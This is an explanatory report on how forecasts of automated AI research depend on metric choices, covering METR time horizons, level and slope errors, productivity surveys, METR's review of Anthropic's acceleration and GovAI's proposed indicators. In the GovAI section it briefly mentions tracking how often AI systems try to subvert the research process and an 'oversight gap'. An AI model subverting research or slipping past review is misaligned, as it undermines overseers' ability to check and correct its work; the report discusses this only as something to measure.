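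Other parts of AI research, such as improving prompts or making models run faster, allow cheap and quick tests even for large models. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do better on these than on pre-training. A separate pair of cost curves for each kind of work would test that expectation and show whether results on a small contest like NanoGPT predict results on other kinds of work.

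## How the choice of metric changes forecasts of automated research

Forecasts of automated AI research start from measurements like those in the preceding sections. A forecaster chooses a metric, fits a trend to past scores, sets a threshold for automated research, and adds time for the abilities the metric leaves out. Each choice can move the forecast date, some by months and others by years.

### AI 2027 and the saturation of RE-Bench

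*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, drew on two models of when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do all the coding the company's best engineer does, faster and more cheaply. One model extended a trend in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The other, called benchmarks and gaps, started from an estimate that agents would saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering tasks, in 2026. It then added time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as longer projects, larger code bases, work without ready-made feedback, and lower cost.

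The first step of this forecast held up well, since Claude Opus 4.6 nearly saturated RE-Bench in early 2026. But a saturated benchmark can't measure how quickly agents are closing the remaining gaps, so the forecasters had to estimate by judgment how long most of those gaps would take to close.

A forecaster who adds up the medians of such estimates will probably predict a date that is too early. Suppose the median estimate for each of six gaps is 3 months, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between half a month and 18 months. The six medians add up to 18 months. But a gap can take 15 months longer than its median and at most 3 months less, so long delays pull the average above the median. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution (normal on a logarithmic scale), each gap takes 8 months on average and the six together take 48.

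In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this approach with a new model that extrapolates METR's time horizon instead of RE-Bench scores. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the team's view that the time horizon is "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The new model forecast full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did, mainly because the team assumed that partly automated research would speed up progress less. But Mowshowitz judges that the pace METR found at Anthropic in October 2026 is several months ahead of the original scenario.

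Thomas Kwa of METR published a simplified version of the new model, with eight parameters, in February 2026. According to METR's *Notes*, it predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. This is a much stricter threshold than the development of a superhuman coder, because research also includes choosing experiments and interpreting results.

Two forecasters who agree about how fast AI is improving can still give dates years apart if they use different thresholds for automation, because a small change in the threshold can mean a large change in output. If AI does a share f of a team's work in almost no time and people do the rest, the team finishes 1/(1 − f) times as much. That is 2 times as much at 50% automation, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%.

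### METR's time horizon

The time horizon expresses an agent's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and averages their successful times. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time t. The curve can be written as

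P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives a success rate of 80%.

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at just under 12 hours and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 10 minutes. The two differ by a factor of ten, compared with about five for earlier models. Both horizons are measured by how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster.

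The human times come from people new to the code and the project. A professional who knows a project well would be faster, so a 12-hour horizon corresponds to less than 12 hours of that person's work. The tasks also have clear success criteria that a program can check.

A 50% success rate usually combines tasks the agent can do reliably with tasks it can't do at all. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited attempts would therefore raise its success rate on these tasks from about a half to about two thirds. The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p = 0.5, would wrongly predict 98% after six attempts.

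METR has struggled to keep its tasks hard enough. By early 2026, its *Progress Report* (2026) described even an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The horizon is therefore least precise for the strongest models, which matter most to a forecast.

The trend also depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR (2026) recalculated its results with the expanded task set, its estimate of the 50% horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (about 4.3 months). The estimate for the whole record, which begins in 2019, hardly changed and is about 6.5 months.

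### Level errors and slope errors

If a horizon doubles every D months, the time it needs to reach a target is

D × log₂(target / current horizon).

A level error, in which the estimate of the current horizon is wrong by some factor, shifts the forecast by the same amount however distant the target is. If the estimate is five times too long and the doubling time D is 4 months, the forecast is too early by 4 × log₂ 5 = 9.3 months.

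A slope error is an error in the doubling time, and its effect grows with the distance to the target. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months at 4 months per doubling and 46 months at 7 months. For a ten-thousandfold increase, the figures are 53 and 93 months. Slope errors can therefore shift a forecast by years, compared with months for a level error of ordinary size.

Starting from the two horizons of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, this table shows when a horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work:

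| Version of the horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% success | June 2028 | April 2030 |

The same model and threshold thus give dates almost three years apart. The two dates suit different needs, so the later one is not simply more cautious. A company that can easily check an agent's work and try again may get a lot of value from a 50% success rate. It needs a rate closer to 80%, or far higher, when failures are serious or hard to notice.

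The table assumes the two versions keep the same doubling time. If the gap between them keeps widening, as it did from about fivefold to tenfold, the 80% version must be growing more slowly than the other. The apparent error in level would then become an error in growth rate.

Doubling times can also shrink. One version of the trend in AI 2027's models made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, a hundredfold increase takes about 20 months, instead of 27 with a constant doubling time. The gap widens quickly for larger increases, because all the doublings, however many, fit within 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. On such a curve, the starting level and the threshold hardly affect the date for very capable AI. The date depends mostly on the 10% figure, which a few years of past data cannot measure well.

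### Best and typical scores in developers' reports

Forecast dates can also change depending on whether developers report the best run or a typical run from their own tests. Suppose an agent's scores on a research test average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the developer has set a warning threshold at 1.0. The best of ten runs will average about 1.11, which is already over the threshold. If the average score rises by 0.1 every four months, a typical run will take another eight months to reach it.

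Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported the best speed-up for optimizing kernels but the average speed-up for training a language model. Either kind of score is useful if it is labeled. A best score suits a safety threshold, where missing a dangerous ability is the greater risk, while a typical score suits a productivity forecast.

By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's risk report relied heavily on evidence from inside the company, including a survey of how staff used the model. In the system card for Opus 4.6, sixteen employees estimated how much the model had raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If the person who answered 700% had said 100%, the mean would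 have been about 115%, so one answer can raise the mean by about a third.

### Research tasks completed at OpenAI

Records of real work avoid some of the problems of tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

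| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which implies that the horizon doubled about every five months. This estimate is rough because it rests on two points for each month and the March horizon lies outside the measured range, but the slope is close to METR's.

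METR had already measured a horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in February, more than five times OpenAI's October figure. At METR's recent doubling time, that gap corresponds to about ten months. OpenAI's lower figure is not surprising, because real research tasks depend more on earlier work and often have less clear success criteria.

The averages also don't show how much success rates differ between kinds of work. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of each, the average would be 52%. If monitoring then grew to 70% of the tasks, the average would rise to 63% even if the agents had not improved. To measure a trend reliably, researchers have to keep the mix of tasks fixed or report each kind separately.

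Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report with the same main title, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the completion rates, because the goal concerns what the system can do rather than how often it does so alone. Only the rates show how much work a researcher can hand over. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says overall progress will probably not keep pace with its measures of code and experiments.

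### From code output to research output

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) asked what this implies about a researcher's total output. In the simplest version of the calculation, output is

(code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, output rises by M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, each researcher produces 2.83 times as much.

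Kwa's estimate depends little on how easily code can replace other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. An eightfold rise in code means that AI made coding very much faster and researchers moved their time to other things if the two are poor substitutes, or that AI made coding only somewhat faster and researchers spent more time on it if they are good substitutes. These effects nearly cancel when M is close to 8.

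The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at 0.5 but describes as highly uncertain. The same data imply 1.9 times the output if researchers used to spend 30% of their time on coding, and 4.3 times if they spent 70%.

AI may also have made the code longer. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI. Dividing an eightfold increase in lines by the central estimate of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase in useful code, and researchers' output then rises 2.1 times. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable estimate but notes that others at METR disagree.

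Research will speed up less than researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed-up of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, multiplying labour by 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. This could explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling its progress, even if each researcher was producing more than twice as much.

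### Old tasks, new tasks and value

When AI makes some tasks easier, people do more of them, so the gain can be measured in three ways. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use all three in *Formal Uplift*: the gain on old tasks, the gain in value and the gain on new tasks. *Task Substitution and Uplift* explains why the gain in value should normally lie between the other two.

In Kwa's simplest case, AI makes coding eight times as fast but does not speed up other work, and researchers continue to divide their time equally between the two.

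| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: how much faster people could do their former work | 1 / (0.5/8 + 0.5) | 1.8 |
| Value: how much more their work is worth | 8^0.5 | 2.8 |
| New tasks: how much longer their present work would take without AI | 8 × 0.5 + 0.5 | 4.5 |

The last measure exaggerates most when people use AI for tasks they would never have done without it, which Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks. The program might have taken days to write without AI, but it was not necessarily worth days of work.

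A METR analysis of transcripts from Claude Code, a coding agent, has the same limitation. METR (2026) estimated that the tasks for which seven of its technical staff used the agent would have taken them 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on the true productivity gain, which it believes is substantially lower.

Surveys can ask about value directly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported at the median that AI had made them about 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the survey asked about value. With one wording, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. They expected the gain to grow more slowly in the second year than in the first, whereas many forecasts assume that growth will speed up.

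People can badly misjudge such gains. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A newer trial would be the best check, but METR (2026) found that many developers now refuse to participate because they don't want to work without AI. Those who expect the largest gains are the most likely to stay away, so the newer trial probably underestimates the effect.

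### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic measured the company's models rather than its researchers' productivity. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main metric, AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

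The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give figures between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for this lower figure. Earlier scores may have underrated Anthropic's models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

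*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would contribute about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and other causes about 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

These small differences matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in an August report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version of that report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models were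 low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. With an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8, a measurement of 1.97 could not establish that the true factor was below 2.

Faster progress on an index may also not reflect faster progress in ability. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. Suppose a model's score goes from 140 to 150 in one year and from 150 to 170 in the next. The rate of progress has doubled only if the step from 150 to 160 is as large as the step from 140 to 150. Stretching or compressing parts of the scale would leave every ranking unchanged but could remove the acceleration.

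Lewis's objection is weaker when several different measures accelerate together. METR also had other evidence that Anthropic redacted. In public data, Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check, so the acceleration may not extend to research in general.

### What doubled progress implies about researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's estimate to infer how much AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers. If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because two other inputs have not sped up in the same way.

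1. Capabilities improve through larger training runs and through better algorithms. If training compute grows at its old rate, better algorithms must supply all the extra progress. They would have to arrive 3 times as fast if they used to account for half of progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two thirds.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, researchers must work at the square of that rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the first step, which gives 4 to 9 times.
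3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra arrives at about 10 times, with great uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits the calculation. But the calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. If algorithms used to account for half of progress, a doubling of overall progress implies that researchers work 9 times as fast before the third step. Replacing the doubling with 1.4, the figure for all developers, gives 3.2 times. METR's alternative analyses put the starting figure between 1.1 and 2.9, which gives a range of 1.4 to 23 times.

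Kwa's figures look very different from Cotra's. In Kwa's model, a researcher gain of about 3.5 times is enough to double the pace of research. Much of the disagreement arises because Kwa's doubling refers to research alone, while Cotra's includes the effect of larger training runs and accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find. A forecast that takes "2×" from one source and a formula from the other can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

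### GovAI's proposed indicators

No single metric is enough to determine how far automation has gone. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026), a paper from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposes 14 metrics to use together. They fall into three groups, which track the extent of automation, its effect on AI progress, and its effect on oversight.

Several metrics concern inputs that companies already know, such as the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how much compute goes to different uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers' work. It would also rise if a company built larger data centres, so it is more informative alongside records of how researchers spend their time. OpenAI's November report, for example, compares the use of agents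 with the cost of human labour and shows where researchers spend their time.

Other indicators measure oversight, which forecasts of speed leave out. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They suggest recording when AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what permissions AI systems have, and how often those systems try to subvert the research process. Companies could also recheck past work to see how many AI errors human reviewers missed, though this would take the most effort.

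They recommend separate figures for safety research and for work that makes models more capable. An average speed-up of two could mean that both kinds of research are twice as fast, or that capabilities research is three times as fast and safety research has hardly changed. These possibilities have very different consequences, but a date for automated research does not distinguish them.

Much of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report some of it confidentially to governments, which might publish industry-wide totals. Outside forecasters could then check a trend without seeing any one company's secrets, although totals would hide a company far ahead of the others.

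### One ability or two

Nearly all these trends come from tasks whose results are easy to check. Forecasters disagree about how well the trends apply to research in which people must decide what is worth doing.

Those who expect early automation have good evidence that the trends extend beyond software, because METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels. If open-ended research follows the same pattern, agents are weaker at it now but are improving at a similar rate, so this weakness delays automation by months. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year.

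Recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz also cites the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Cotra goes further with a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year.

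In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect faster progress on narrow, checkable tasks, such as making models more efficient, but not explosive progress across the field. They see judgment and creativity in open-ended work as a separate bottleneck, though they leave open whether AI must overcome it to improve itself. Their reasoning follows Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the overall speedup. If AI makes half of the work in research 100 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole becomes only 1.98 times as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work that much, research becomes 9.2 times as fast.

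Anthropic gives this view some support. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgment about which goals to pursue. METR's assessment makes the strongest form of the view harder to defend, because Anthropic seems to have sped up a great deal while people still chose the goals. This evidence fits the possibility that automating the checkable work is enough to double progress but not to multiply it by ten.

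Repeating the shadow evaluations, in which agents work on the questions of unpublished papers, would test both views. If acceptance rates stayed flat over several generations of models while time horizons grew tenfold, forecasters who treat open-ended research as the same ability at a lower level would have to make their predicted dates years later. If acceptance rates rose along with time horizons, without special training or a new framework for each project, Kapoor and Narayanan would have much less reason to believe there is a separate bottleneck. They plan to run such evaluations regularly.

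The two projects in the first study are too few to show a trend, so the number of projects would have to be much larger. If one generation of agents succeeded on 4 of 40 projects and the next on 16 of 40, the 95% confidence intervals would be 3% to 24% and 25% to 57%, which just avoid overlapping. At $3,000 per project, model calls for 40 projects would cost $120,000. The projects would also require computing and weeks of experts' time.

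A company could provide a different test by timing whole research projects, from choosing a question to producing a result that others adopt. If projects and coding both became much faster, the skeptics would have to explain how the human part had kept up. If coding became ten times faster but projects took nearly as long as before, forecasters would have to explain why the time saved had so little effect.
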